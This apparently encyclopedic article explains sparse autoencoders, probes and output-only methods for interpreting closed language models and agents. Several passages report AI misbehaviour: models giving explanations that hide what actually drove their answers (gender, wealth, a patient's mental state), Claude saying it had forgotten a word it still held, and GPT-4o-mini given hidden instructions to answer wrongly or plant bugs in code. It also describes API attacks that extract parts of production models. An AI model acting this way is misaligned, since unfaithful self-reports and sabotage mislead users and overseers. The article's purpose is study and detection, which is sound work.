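# Concept-based interpretability for closed commercial AI models and AI agents

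## What does a sparse autoencoder need from the model it explains?

Concept-based interpretability is a branch of AI research that explains a model's behaviour through human-understandable concepts found in, or tested against, its internal representations. It mostly studies large language models, the systems behind chatbots, coding tools and AI agents. Developers train these models on enormous amounts of text, which sets billions of numerical weights whose individual roles no one chose. Researchers look at the numbers a model computes between the text a user enters and the text it returns, and try to work out which concepts those numbers stand for, such as a bridge, a programming error or a dilemma.

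The best-known tool in concept-based interpretability is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that reconstructs a model's internal activations from a few active entries in a large dictionary. Researchers developed SAEs mostly on models whose weights anyone can download, but companies sell the most capable models as services that return only text. How much an SAE can do with those models depends on what it needs to read from a model and insert into it.

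### Activations and directions

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers, passes the lists through a stack of layers, and after the last layer computes a probability for every possible next token. The list it computes for a token at a given layer is called an activation. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers, according to *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). The research model Pythia-70M has 6 layers and activations of 512 numbers.

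Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which each layer reads from a running sum, called the residual stream, and adds its output to that sum. SAE researchers often work with the residual stream because, at any depth, it contains the contributions of every earlier layer.

The individual numbers in an activation are a poor guide to its meaning, since one number may respond to several unrelated things. SAE research therefore rests on two hypotheses, which Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic set out in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024). The linear representation hypothesis holds that a model represents a concept as a direction in the space of activations, and that the concept is more strongly present the further an activation extends along that direction. The superposition hypothesis adds that a space with many dimensions has room for far more almost-perpendicular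 directions than dimensions, and that networks use these directions to represent more concepts than an activation has numbers. If both are right, an activation is the sum of a few directions from a very large set, and the task is to find that set. Templeton and colleagues consider the theory useful but concede that nobody has tested it very thoroughly.

### The dictionary

An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. In the standard form that Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, describe, the encoder takes an activation $x$, a list of $d$ numbers, and computes

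$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc})$$

$W_{enc}$ is a table of learned weights with $n$ rows, one for each feature in the dictionary. Multiplying $x$ by it gives $n$ scores, each of which measures how far $x$ points the way that row does. $b_{enc}$ is a list of $n$ learned offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The result $z$ lists how active each feature is. The dictionary is larger than the activation it describes, so $n$ exceeds $d$, often many times over. The decoder then rebuilds the activation:

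$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}$$

Each column of $W_{dec}$ is one feature's direction, a list of $d$ numbers, and $b_{dec}$ is another learned offset. Training adjusts the weights and offsets to make the following quantity small on average over a great many activations:

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is the sparsity penalty, the sum of the feature activations multiplied by a coefficient $\lambda$ that the researcher picks. Neither term measures whether people can understand the features, so it is an empirical finding that they often can.

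A case small enough to do by hand has activations of two numbers and a dictionary of three features. Let the feature directions be arrows of length one at 0, 120 and 240 degrees:

$$v_1 = (1, 0), \quad v_2 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right), \quad v_3 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right)$$

Suppose these three directions are both the rows of $W_{enc}$ and the columns of $W_{dec}$, and the offsets are zero. If the input is twice the first direction, $x = (2, 0)$, the scores are $(2, -1, -1)$, because the cosine of 120 degrees is minus one half. ReLU leaves $(2, 0, 0)$, so only the correct concept is active, even though the input has just two numbers to represent three concepts. Decoding gives $2v_1 = (2, 0)$, which is exactly the input.

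The same example shows why the penalty is needed. The three arrows sum to zero, so the codes $(3, 1, 1)$ and $(2, 0, 0)$ both decode to $(2, 0)$ with zero reconstruction error. The penalty favors the second code because it adds $5\lambda$ to the loss for the first and only $2\lambda$ for the second. The example also shows a limit of the method. If the first two concepts are present together at strength one, the input is $v_1 + v_2$, the scores are $(\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{1}{2}, -1)$, and the decoder returns the input at half its size. Overlapping directions interfere with each other when they are active at once, so the method depends on only a few concepts being present at a time. In thousands of dimensions, the directions can overlap far less than these three do, so the method tolerates many more active features.

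The penalty also pulls active features below their true values, an effect called shrinkage. For a code of the form $(a, 0, 0)$, the loss is $(2 - a)^2 + \lambda a$, which is smallest at $a = 2 - \lambda/2$, slightly below the true value of 2. To avoid shrinkage, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) dropped the penalty and had the encoder keep only the $k$ highest scores, a design known as TopK. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) trained SAEs for Google's downloadable Gemma 3 models, and instead gave each feature a learned threshold and penalised the number of active features. These changes improve the dictionary, but every version still needs $x$ as input.

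### What each step takes from the model

Researchers go from a bare model to a tested explanation in four steps, which make different demands on it.

| Step | Run the model at scale? | Read activations? | Write activations? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect activations | Yes | Yes | No |
| Train the dictionary | Not if the activations are stored | Stored ones suffice | No |
| Label features from examples | Yes, over a large body of text | Yes | No |
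| Test features by steering or ablation | No, a few prompts can suffice | Yes | Yes |

**Collecting** means running text through the model and recording the activation at a chosen layer for every token. The number of activations varies widely between studies. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) collected 210,000 from Pythia-70M in about 40 seconds on a single processor. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* used five million from each model. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) recorded one layer of the nine-billion-parameter Qwen3.5-9B for each of a billion tokens, which is roughly eight terabytes of data at two bytes per number.

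**Training** the dictionary on stored activations does not require access to the model, but the activations can take up a lot of disk space. *Llama Scope* (2024) estimated that saving all of its activations would have taken about two terabytes. It instead generated them during training and discarded them after use, which made it possible to train SAEs for an eight-billion-parameter model on one Nvidia A100. With this method, training a second dictionary of a different size means generating the same activations again. Some refinements do use the model during training. McDougall and colleagues finished training a few of their SAEs by passing error signals back through Gemma, so that the dictionary would favour features that matter for the model's predictions.

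**Labelling** comes next because a trained dictionary is only a numbered list of directions. The usual method is to run a large collection of text through the model, pull out the passages where a feature is most active, and identify what they have in common. A second language model now generally does this last step. McDougall and colleagues also had a model check the labels. It wrote an explanation after seeing passages with and without the feature, then used that explanation to sort a shuffled set of further passages. Researchers who already have a concept in mind can take a shortcut. *Qwen-Scope* (Alibaba's Qwen Team, 2026) describes comparing average feature activations on texts with and without some property, then taking the features with the largest gap.

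Templeton and colleagues had to compare several kinds of input before labeling one feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's commercial models, as "errors in code". The feature was active on a misspelled variable name in Python code but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence, which suggested it didn't represent typos in general. It was also active on similar bugs in C and Scheme, and on division by zero and invalid inputs, which suggested it wasn't limited to Python or to misspellings.

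**Testing** is the step that needs write access. Examples show when a feature is active, and a feature could be reliably active on code errors while doing nothing to the model's output. To find out, a researcher changes the activation while the model is running and lets the later layers carry on from the altered version. Steering adds or removes a direction:

$$h' = h + \alpha d$$

where $h$ is the original activation, $d$ here stands for the feature's direction, and $\alpha$ sets the strength, with negative values suppressing the feature. Ablation is the special case of setting a feature's contribution to zero. When Templeton and colleagues forced the code-error feature to three times its highest observed value, Claude invented an error message for a correct program. Forced far below zero, it made Claude predict the output that a buggy program would have given without the bug. Their most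 famous example is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. At ten times its maximum, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Pushed to around a hundred times, features typically reduced the model to nonsense such as one token repeated without end.

Ablation shows which features a particular output depends on. Templeton and colleagues gave the model a sentence in which John says he wants to be alone, followed by "John feels", and measured how removing each active feature changed its preference for "sad" over "happy". The two features that mattered most represented wanting solitude and sadness. Across that prompt and one other, how active a feature was had a correlation of only 0.12 with how much its removal mattered. A list of the most active features is therefore a weak guide to causes, but it is all that someone who can only read activations has. Features that are easy to interpret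 don't always steer a model well either. In *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025) scored all 65,536 features of an SAE on an image model and found that about 19% were above average on both interpretability and steerability. Researchers still disagree about how far to trust SAE features.

Steering also has practical uses. The Qwen Team had a model that switched to Chinese partway through answering an English prompt. They ranked the features active on the bad response, found one for Chinese-language text near the top, and suppressed it, which kept the answer in English.

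### Probes

Probes are an older alternative to SAEs that requires fewer resources. A probe is a simple classifier trained on labelled activations to detect one chosen property. To build one for deception, a researcher collects honest and deceptive passages, records the model's activation on each, and fits a weighted sum of the activation values that is high for deceptive passages and low for honest ones. A simpler version subtracts one group's average activation from the other's and uses the difference as a direction, which can also be used for steering.

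An SAE differs from a probe mainly in not needing labels. A probe needs a new set of labels for every concept, and it finds only what its builder thought to look for. An SAE trains on unlabelled activations and learns its whole dictionary at once, though training it takes much more compute up front. Templeton and colleagues found a feature for internal conflict, a concept for which probably no one would have assembled a labelled dataset in advance. In one test, they asked Claude to forget a word, which a transformer cannot do while the word is still in its context. Claude replied that it had forgotten the word, but the feature was active just before the reply. When they strengthened the feature, Claude revealed the word and wrote that it could not forget it.

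They also compared the methods directly on seven concepts, using only the one or two examples that had led them to each feature. Steering with the SAE feature worked for all seven, while steering with the difference between examples worked for two. This is limited evidence for SAEs, because they had picked cases where the feature was already known to work, and they accept that the simpler method may do as well or better with plenty of labelled examples. The comparison makes no practical difference to someone outside the company that owns the model, since a probe needs access to activations just as an SAE does.

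### Open-weight and closed models

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. With a suitable computer, they can then run the model, copy any activation to disk and overwrite any activation with another. All four steps are then possible with enough effort and money. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) gave the high cost of training a full suite of SAEs as a reason why research outside industry was limited. Developers have responded by publishing SAEs along with their models. The Qwen Team released SAEs for every layer of seven Qwen models. For a model with activations of 4,096 numbers, each SAE has about 65,000 features.

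Only the developer of a closed model holds its weights, and everyone else uses the model through a product or a programming interface (API). A customer with a large enough budget can run a closed model over a billion tokens but cannot read or write any of its activations. Even if the developer published a finished dictionary, the customer could not use it, because each SAE describes one layer of one model and needs that model's activations as input.

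SAEs can work on commercial models despite their size and heavy refinement. In early 2024 nobody knew whether SAEs would scale, though Anthropic's interpretability team had shown that they worked on a transformer with a single layer. On 21 May 2024 Templeton and colleagues published SAEs for the version of Claude 3 Sonnet that Anthropic was then selling. The largest dictionary had about 34 million features, although some 65% of them never became active in a test on ten million tokens. Fewer than 300 were active on a typical token, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations. Sixteen days later, OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) presented a dictionary of 16 million features for GPT-4, which Gao and colleagues had trained on activations from 40 billion tokens. They used the same kind of autoencoder on GPT-4 as on GPT-2 small, an old open model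 that runs on a laptop.

Both models are several generations old, and the dictionaries were far from complete. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions, its predictions became only as good as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. Larger models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same accuracy, and Templeton and colleagues thought that finding every feature in every layer of Sonnet would take more computing power than training the model had. These problems come from model size and would be just as bad for an open-weight model as big as GPT-4.

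Sparse autoencoders worked on closed models as soon as someone with the weights tried them, so the main barrier for outsiders in 2024 was access. OpenAI released its code, a full set of autoencoders for GPT-2 small, and a web page for browsing features from both GPT-2 small and GPT-4. For GPT-4, outsiders had only the web page, where they could look at passages OpenAI had already processed but could not run a new sentence through the autoencoder. Anthropic withheld even the size of Claude 3 Sonnet, for both safety and competitive reasons. Developers have since studied their own models in more depth, including with natural language autoencoders, which turn an activation into text and back into an activation. Access can range from a customer's black-box view of outputs alone, through grey-box access to some internal information, to the developer's white-box view of everything.

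Even if every company published its model weights, researchers would still have trouble using SAEs to explain AI agents. An agent is a language model that a surrounding program allows to act. It calls a tool, receives the result and decides what to do next, perhaps hundreds of times. Explaining its behavior means explaining a trajectory, the full record of instructions, reasoning, tool calls, results and messages, but an SAE describes one token at one layer. Gao and colleagues trained theirs on passages of 64 tokens, and the training text for the Claude dictionaries contained no conversations in the format that Claude's users see, let alone records of tool use. Google DeepMind (2025) hopes that researchers will use its Gemma dictionaries to audit and debug agents. Because Gemma's weights are public, those researchers can read and change any activation at every step. They still have to find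 which steps mattered, and whether a feature active at one step had anything to do with what the agent did later. An outside investigator studying a commercial agent built on a closed model has the same problem and cannot see the activations at all.

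## What can be learned from a closed model's outputs alone?

Customers can't read a closed model's activations, but they can send it as many prompts as their budget allows and analyse its outputs. These are usually text, though some providers also return next-token probabilities, which have an exact mathematical relation to the activation at the model's last layer. Researchers can use these outputs to test whether a concept in the prompt affects an answer, and whether the model's explanation mentions the concepts that affected the answer. They can't work out how the model represents a concept, because many different internal representations would produce the same outputs.

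### What the interfaces return

OpenAI's *Create a model response*, the reference page for the company's main API, lists the extra data that customers can request with an answer. Most of it comes from tools, such as the sources of a web search or the output of code the model ran. Customers can also request log-probabilities, which are the logarithms of the probabilities the model assigned to each token it wrote and to the most likely alternatives. APIs that offer log-probabilities return them for only the most likely tokens at each position, typically 20 or fewer, out of a vocabulary of about 100,000 in a model like GPT-4.

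Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, but customers don't see all of this text. OpenAI's API returns the reasoning tokens only in encrypted form, so a customer's program can send them back on the next turn but nobody outside the company can read them. OpenAI can also generate a summary of the reasoning, but the summary isn't direct evidence of what the model computed. Several companies also sell embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a passage for purposes such as search, but these usually come from a separate model built to produce them.

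Log-probabilities have become scarcer as reasoning models have replaced older ones. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) used them to compare open models with closed ones, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. It excluded Anthropic's Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-5 family on the grounds that neither gives customers any log-probabilities. However, the developer who posted *GPT-5.1/5.2* on OpenAI's forum got them from GPT-5.1 by switching reasoning off. They disappeared when the developer also forced the answer into a fixed data format. With reasoning on, the API rejects requests for log-probabilities, according to error messages that users collected in the thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*. Users in another thread, *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, trace the restriction back to o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model.

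According to OpenAI's guidance for the GPT-6 models, users can switch reasoning off in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna but not in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. If log-probabilities are still available only with reasoning off, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol never return them.

### Log-odds

Log-probabilities are worth having because of how a language model produces them. At its last layer, the model has turned the text so far into a final activation $z$, a list of $d$ numbers. It has also learned a list $u_t$ of the same length for every token $t$ in its vocabulary. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives the dot product $z \cdot u_t$, which is that token's score, or logit. The softmax function then turns all the scores into probabilities:

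$$P(t) = \frac{\exp(z \cdot u_t)}{\sum_s \exp(z \cdot u_s)}$$

The sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary. Taking logarithms gives

$$\log P(t) = z \cdot u_t - C, \qquad C = \log \sum_s \exp(z \cdot u_s)$$

Someone who has log-probabilities for only a handful of tokens can't compute $C$, which depends on all of them. But $C$ is the same for every token, so it cancels when we subtract one log-probability from another. For a question with a positive and a negative answer,

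$$\log P(+) - \log P(-) = z \cdot (u_+ - u_-)$$

The left side is the log-odds, which a customer can calculate from two numbers the API returns. The right side measures how far the last-layer activation extends along one direction, which is the difference between the two answers' lists. It has the same form as a probe's score, but the model learned these weights in training and the customer never sees them.

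Suppose a model answering a yes-or-no question assigns probability 0.8 to "yes" and 0.2 to "no". The log-probabilities are −0.22 and −1.61, and the log-odds are 1.39. If the model had instead assigned 0.08 to "yes", 0.02 to "no" and 0.9 to other ways to begin a reply, the log-odds would still be 1.39.

If deleting one sentence from the prompt moves the probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4, the log-odds fall to 0.41. The deletion changes the activation from $z$ to some $z'$, and the log-odds drop by $(z - z') \cdot (u_+ - u_-) = 0.98$. Chlenski and colleagues call this drop the attribution of the sentence. They measured it for 27,516 segments of 3,270 yes-or-no prompts to find out whether open models respond to the same deletions as closed ones.

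An attribution depends on both the size of the change in $z$ and its angle to the answer direction, $u_+ - u_-$. A deletion can change the activation a great deal and still have an attribution of zero if the change is perpendicular to that direction. A zero means that the sentence had no effect on this choice, but the model may still have represented the sentence's contents in detail.

A customer can learn very little of $z$ from log-odds, because $z$ has thousands of entries and each answer direction gives only one number. A set of $K$ log-probabilities gives at most $K - 1$ independent differences. Computing the log-odds also requires both answers to be among the top $K$ tokens. Chlenski and colleagues therefore kept to classification tasks, where the likely answers are a small, predictable set. They expected many more missing values on open-ended questions.

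When an API returns no log-probabilities, researchers can estimate the log-odds by asking the same question many times and counting the answers. With 100 samples, the estimate of a true log-odds of 1.39 has a standard error of about 0.25, which is small enough to detect large effects. Counting works badly for rare answers, because a reply with a probability of one in ten thousand will almost never appear in 100 samples. With reasoning models, each sample contains different reasoning text, so the final answer comes from a different activation each time. The answer frequencies average over these activations, so the log-odds no longer measure the projection of any single $z$.

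### Different interiors, identical outputs

Even a customer who had the exact probability of every token for every prompt could not work out the model's interior. Let $A$ be any invertible matrix with $d$ rows and $d$ columns. Replace every last-layer activation $z$ with $Az$, and every token's list $u_t$ with $A^{-\top}u_t$, where $A^{-\top}$ is the transpose of the inverse of $A$. Then

$$(Az) \cdot (A^{-\top}u_t) = z^\top A^\top A^{-\top} u_t = z \cdot u_t$$

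Every score stays the same, and so does every probability.

To see how this affects directions, suppose each activation has two numbers, with $z = (2.39, 1)$, $u_+ = (1, 0)$ and $u_- = (0, 1)$. The scores are 2.39 and 1, and the log-odds are 1.39 as before. Now let $A$ add the second number of an activation to the first, so that $z$ becomes $(3.39, 1)$. The matching token lists become $(1, -1)$ and $(0, 1)$, and the scores are still 2.39 and 1. But the angle between the two answers' directions has changed from 90 to 135 degrees. Outputs therefore can't determine even the angle between two directions, let alone which directions stand for concepts.

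This ambiguity is harmless for some purposes. Someone who knew the last-layer activations up to an unknown $A$ could still train a probe on them, because a probe with weights $w$ on $z$ gives exactly the same scores as one with weights $A^{-\top}w$ on $Az$.

The earlier layers are a much bigger problem, because they influence the output only through $z$. Any earlier layers that compute the same $z$ for every prompt will produce the same outputs, whatever concepts they use. Similarly, a program that multiplies by repeated addition and one that looks up answers in a table can give identical products, so nobody could tell from the products which program was used. In practice researchers have even less information, because they see outputs for only a finite number of prompts. To infer anything about an internal concept from outputs, they need a further assumption about how the model works.

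### What researchers recovered in 2024

In March 2024, two papers presented methods for recovering facts about the last layer of commercial models from their APIs: *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues) and *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta). Both methods relied on a model's vocabulary having far more entries than its activations have dimensions.

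The lists $u_t$ form the rows of a matrix $W$, which has one row for each token and $d$ columns. The full list of scores for a prompt is $Wz$. This list may have 100,000 entries, but only $d$ numbers determine it, so every score list the model can produce lies in a $d$-dimensional subspace. If $d$ were 1 and the vocabulary had three tokens, every score list would lie on one line in three-dimensional space.

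The score lists for $n$ different prompts form the columns of a matrix $Q$. Then $Q = WH$, where the columns of $H$ are the $n$ activations, so $Q$ can't have more than $d$ linearly independent columns. As $n$ grows, the number of independent columns rises until it reaches $d$, then stays there. When Carlini and colleagues tried this on Pythia-1.4B, an open model with activations of 2,048 numbers, the count levelled off at 2,048.

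Factoring $Q$ also gives $W$, but only as $WG$, where $G$ is an unknown invertible matrix. Carlini and colleagues proved that nobody can fully remove this ambiguity, described in the previous section, for a transformer with residual connections. They showed that $G$ can in principle be narrowed down to a rotation, but they had no efficient way to do so. The factorisation also gives the last-layer activations in the same unknown coordinates, but nothing from earlier layers. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the method to those layers, because they are nonlinear.

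Carlini and colleagues found that OpenAI's older commercial models ada and babbage had activations of 1,024 and 2,048 numbers, and recovered both output matrices up to $G$ for less than $20 in total. They also found the activation sizes of two versions of gpt-3.5-turbo, which OpenAI confirmed but asked them not to publish.

Finlayson and colleagues estimated the width of another version of gpt-3.5-turbo. They collected nearly 6,000 outputs and found that the number of linearly independent ones levelled off between 4,600 and 4,650. They took the true width to be 4,096, because developers usually choose powers of two and any corrupted outputs would raise the count. They also suggested that the model used about 7 billion parameters for each token, but this is a guess based on most known models of that width.

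OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs in response to the work by Carlini and colleagues. The cheapest versions of the method needed log-probabilities together with logit bias, an option that lets customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens. One defence Carlini and colleagues proposed was to stop customers from using the two together. In the forum thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a user who tested gpt-5-chat-latest reported that it accepted logit bias but not log-probabilities. Finlayson and colleagues hoped providers would leave such access in place, since customers could use it to check which model they were getting. They thought knowing the size of the activations wouldn't help a competitor much.

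The extraction results are now mostly of historical interest. At best, they gave outsiders the shape of the output layer and a single imprecise view of the last activation. Researchers who want to know which concepts drive a closed model's answers have had more success changing the concepts in the prompt.

### Changing one concept in the prompt

Suppose a model reads restaurant reviews and predicts a rating from one to five stars. To find out how much the service matters to it, one could compare its ratings for reviews that praise the waiters with its ratings for reviews that complain about them. But restaurants with rude waiters may also serve worse food, and the model might be responding to the food. A fairer comparison changes the service in a single review and leaves everything else alone. "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" becomes "Excellent lobster and decor, and friendly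 waiter". If $x$ is the original and $\tilde{x}$ the edited version, the estimated effect of the concept on the model $f$ for that review is

$$f(\tilde{x}) - f(x)$$

Here $f$ returns the probabilities of the five ratings, so the effect is a list of five differences. Averaging these differences over many reviews gives the concept's overall effect.

Writing such edits by hand is slow. In *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023) tested whether a language model could write them instead. They used restaurant reviews that people had already edited to change what was said about the food, service, ambiance or noise. For each edit, they estimated the effect on a rating model from the human version and from a ChatGPT version, then measured the distance between the two estimates. They repeated this for 24 kinds of change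 and five rating models.

The average distance, where 0 is perfect agreement, was 0.30 when ChatGPT had three examples to work from. A much smaller model trained on human edits did slightly better, at 0.28. The researchers also tried searching a pool of existing reviews for one that differed only in the relevant concept, which is up to a thousand times faster than writing a new one. Their best search method scored 0.52, compared with 0.66 for picking a review at random from those with the right value of the concept. Averaging over ten edits or ten matches improved every method.

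Gat and colleagues also call an explanation method order-faithful if, whenever it ranks one concept's effect above another's, the true effects are in that order. They proved that methods based on approximate edits of this kind are order-faithful on average. A method that relies only on patterns in existing data can't guarantee this, because a hidden factor might reverse the true order without changing the data the method uses.

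The guarantee holds only if researchers decide in advance which concepts influence which others and instruct the editing model accordingly. For example, if they change a restaurant from cheap to expensive, they must decide whether the food can improve too. That depends on whether they want to measure the total effect of price or only its direct effect, a choice they can't make from the outputs alone. The five rating models were all open, the largest being Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, but the method used only their outputs.

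Customers can intervene on a model by editing the prompt, which gives them causal evidence that they couldn't get by reading its activations without changing them. But this only works for concepts that are in the prompt. Templeton and colleagues found an internal conflict in Claude that didn't correspond to any phrase in the prompt. A customer could vary the request and watch the replies change, but would have to guess that conflict was the concept to look for.

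### Comparing the effect with the model's explanation

Asking the model to explain which concepts mattered would be easier. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) measured how far such explanations can be trusted, using closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

In one example, GPT-3.5 was asked which of two candidates was better qualified to be a nurse. Candidate A was a 54-year-old man and candidate B a 26-year-old woman, each with a few good qualities. Over 100 trials, the model chose the woman 74% of the time. With the genders swapped and nothing else changed, it chose candidate A, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations often mentioned age and skills, but never gender.

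They turned this comparison into a score with three parts. The causal effect of a concept is the average divergence between the model's answers before and after an edit:

$$CE = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{c'}\sum_{y} P(y \mid x_{c'}) \log \frac{P(y \mid x_{c'})}{P(y \mid x)}$$

In this formula, $x$ is the original question, $x_{c'}$ is the version in which the concept has the new value $c'$, $m$ is the number of new values, and $y$ runs over the possible answers. Using the percentages above, the effect of gender in the nursing question is 0.70 log(0.70/0.26) + 0.30 log(0.30/0.74), or about 0.42. An effect of zero would mean the swap made no difference.

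The explanation-implied effect is the share of the model's explanations that indicate the concept influenced the answer. For gender, it was zero. The faithfulness of the explanations for a question is the correlation between the two measures across all the concepts in the question. It is close to 1 if the model tends to mention the concepts that influence its answer and omit the rest.

Matton and colleagues applied the score to 30 questions from a test of social bias and 30 medical exam questions about hypothetical patients. GPT-4o identified the concepts, wrote the edited questions and judged which concepts each explanation treated as influential. The researchers collected 50 answers to every version of every question and fitted a statistical model that pooled information across similar concepts to reduce noise. The table gives the scores, with 90% credible intervals in brackets.

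| Model | Social bias questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

The oldest model scored highest on both sets, but the intervals overlap so much that the order could easily be due to chance. The individual cases are more informative. In one question, a rich man and a low-income man were helping with a bake sale, and the models had to say which was generally incompetent. All three nearly always replied that they couldn't tell. GPT-4o's explanations always mentioned what the men were doing, which had almost no effect on its answers (0.03), and never mentioned their wealth, which had a large effect (0.64). With the wealth removed, both GPT models often named the man who had asked for help with measurements. Their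 caution apparently came in part from the mention of social status, perhaps because of safety training, but their explanations gave ambiguity as the reason.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's explanations went wrong in a similar way on a medical question about a young woman who had collapsed at cheerleading practice. The concept with the largest effect on the model's choice of treatment was the patient's mental state on arrival, at 0.32, but the explanations never mentioned it. They nearly always mentioned her vital signs and her refusal of further treatment, which had effects of 0.07 and 0.10.

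GPT-3.5 had a higher overall score, but its explanations more often left out the influence of social bias, which is arguably worse than leaving out the influence of safety training. Asking models to avoid stereotypes did not make their explanations more faithful.

These samples are small and come from models that are now several generations old, and GPT-4o made some mistakes in writing the edits. The method can also miss concepts that overlap. If a job application contains both a first name and a pronoun, deleting either one alone may change nothing, because the other still indicates the applicant's gender. The test would then show no effect for either, although the model may depend heavily on gender. Matton and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest editing several concepts at once.

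Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, tested whether models' explanations were consistent with their later behaviour. For instance, a model might explain its answer by proposing a change to the text that would reverse the answer, and a researcher can then make the change and see whether it does. They found that faithfulness varied with the kind of explanation, the model and the task, and concluded that people shouldn't trust such explanations in general. Summaries of reasoning are also generated text about a model's decision, so they need the same kind of check before anyone treats them as evidence of what caused the decision.

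### Follow-up questions

A model's answers to questions about itself can be useful even if we don't assume they are true. In *Predicting the Performance of Black-box Language Models with Follow-up Queries*, Sam, Finzi and Kolter (2025) let a model answer a question, then asked it roughly 50 follow-up questions, such as "Do you think your answer is correct?", and recorded the probability of "yes" for each. Together, these probabilities describe the model's state after the original answer, much as an activation does with thousands of numbers. They then trained a linear classifier, of the kind used for probes, to predict from these probabilities whether the original answer was right.

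AUROC is the chance that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. On a set of factual questions called Natural Questions, the classifier based on follow-up questions reached an AUROC of 0.95 for Llama 3 70B, while a classifier trained on the model's last-layer activations reached only 0.71. But on a test of hate speech detection, the classifier with access to activations scored a perfect 1.0 and the one based on follow-up questions scored 0.79.

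The results on closed models were weaker. On Natural Questions, the classifier scored about 0.68 for both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini. For GPT-4o-mini, asking the original question ten times and checking whether the answers agreed worked slightly better, at 0.70. Follow-up questions did work better than the alternatives on maths and coding problems, with scores between 0.68 and 0.79. When Sam and colleagues estimated GPT-3.5's probabilities by sampling instead of using the exact values, the score fell by less than two percentage points, so the method should also work with APIs that return only text.

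The method did best at detecting that something had changed the model. In one experiment, GPT-4o-mini had hidden instructions either to be helpful or to answer yes-or-no questions wrongly, and a classifier distinguished the two cases 93% of the time. In another, the hidden instructions were to slip bugs into code, and the classifier was right every time. The classifier learned from labelled examples of both kinds, which an investigator who suspects tampering may not have.

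None of this shows which concepts the model was using. Sam and colleagues treat the answers as abstract inputs to a classifier, not as explanations. When they replaced the follow-up questions with unrelated sentences, the model's responses still helped predict whether it had been right, though usually less well, so the predictive power can't come entirely from the model's knowledge of its own reasoning.

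### Which model is answering?

All of these tests compare many responses on the assumption that the same system produced them. That is hard to guarantee for a commercial product, because the provider may update the model, put hidden instructions before every prompt, or send different requests to different models under one name. For example, according to OpenAI's guide to GPT-5.6, requests to "gpt-5.6" go to a model called gpt-5.6-sol. Customers can request that model by its full name, but a study that used only the general name would depend on which model the name referred to at the time.

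Even a fixed version of a model may give varying results. Finlayson and colleagues found that OpenAI's API gave one of several slightly different sets of probabilities for the same query, possibly because copies of the model were running on different hardware. Researchers who make a small edit to a prompt must check that any difference they see is larger than this variation.

Hidden instructions are a particular problem for concept tests. If a hiring product instructs its model to ignore gender, swapping genders in the input measures the combined effect of the model and the instruction. Small changes to such instructions can also go undetected. When Sam and colleagues instructed GPT-4o-mini to be a helpful and cautious assistant, their classifier distinguished the altered version from the original only 54% of the time, close to chance.

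Full probabilities would allow a more exact check. Finlayson and colleagues note that a model's possible outputs form a subspace that depends only on the output matrix $W$ and identifies the model almost uniquely. An observer who measured this subspace, along with the scores for some fixed prompts, could therefore narrow down what a provider had done.

| What changes between two dates | Likely explanation |
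|---|---|
| Neither the scores nor the subspace | No update |
| The scores only | New hidden instructions, or further training of part of the model |
| The scores, with a limited change to the subspace | Light retraining that adds a small correction to the weights |
| The scores and the whole subspace | Full retraining |

Tests on open Pythia models confirmed that the subspace could distinguish even successive checkpoints from a single training run. Using it to detect light retraining was only a proposal. These methods require the kind of access that providers restricted in 2024. Asking the model follow-up questions is a cruder method, but it still works. Sam and colleagues used such questions to distinguish GPT-4o-mini from three other models with an AUROC of 0.998, which suggests that a customer with reference samples from the real model could detect a provider substituting a cheaper one.

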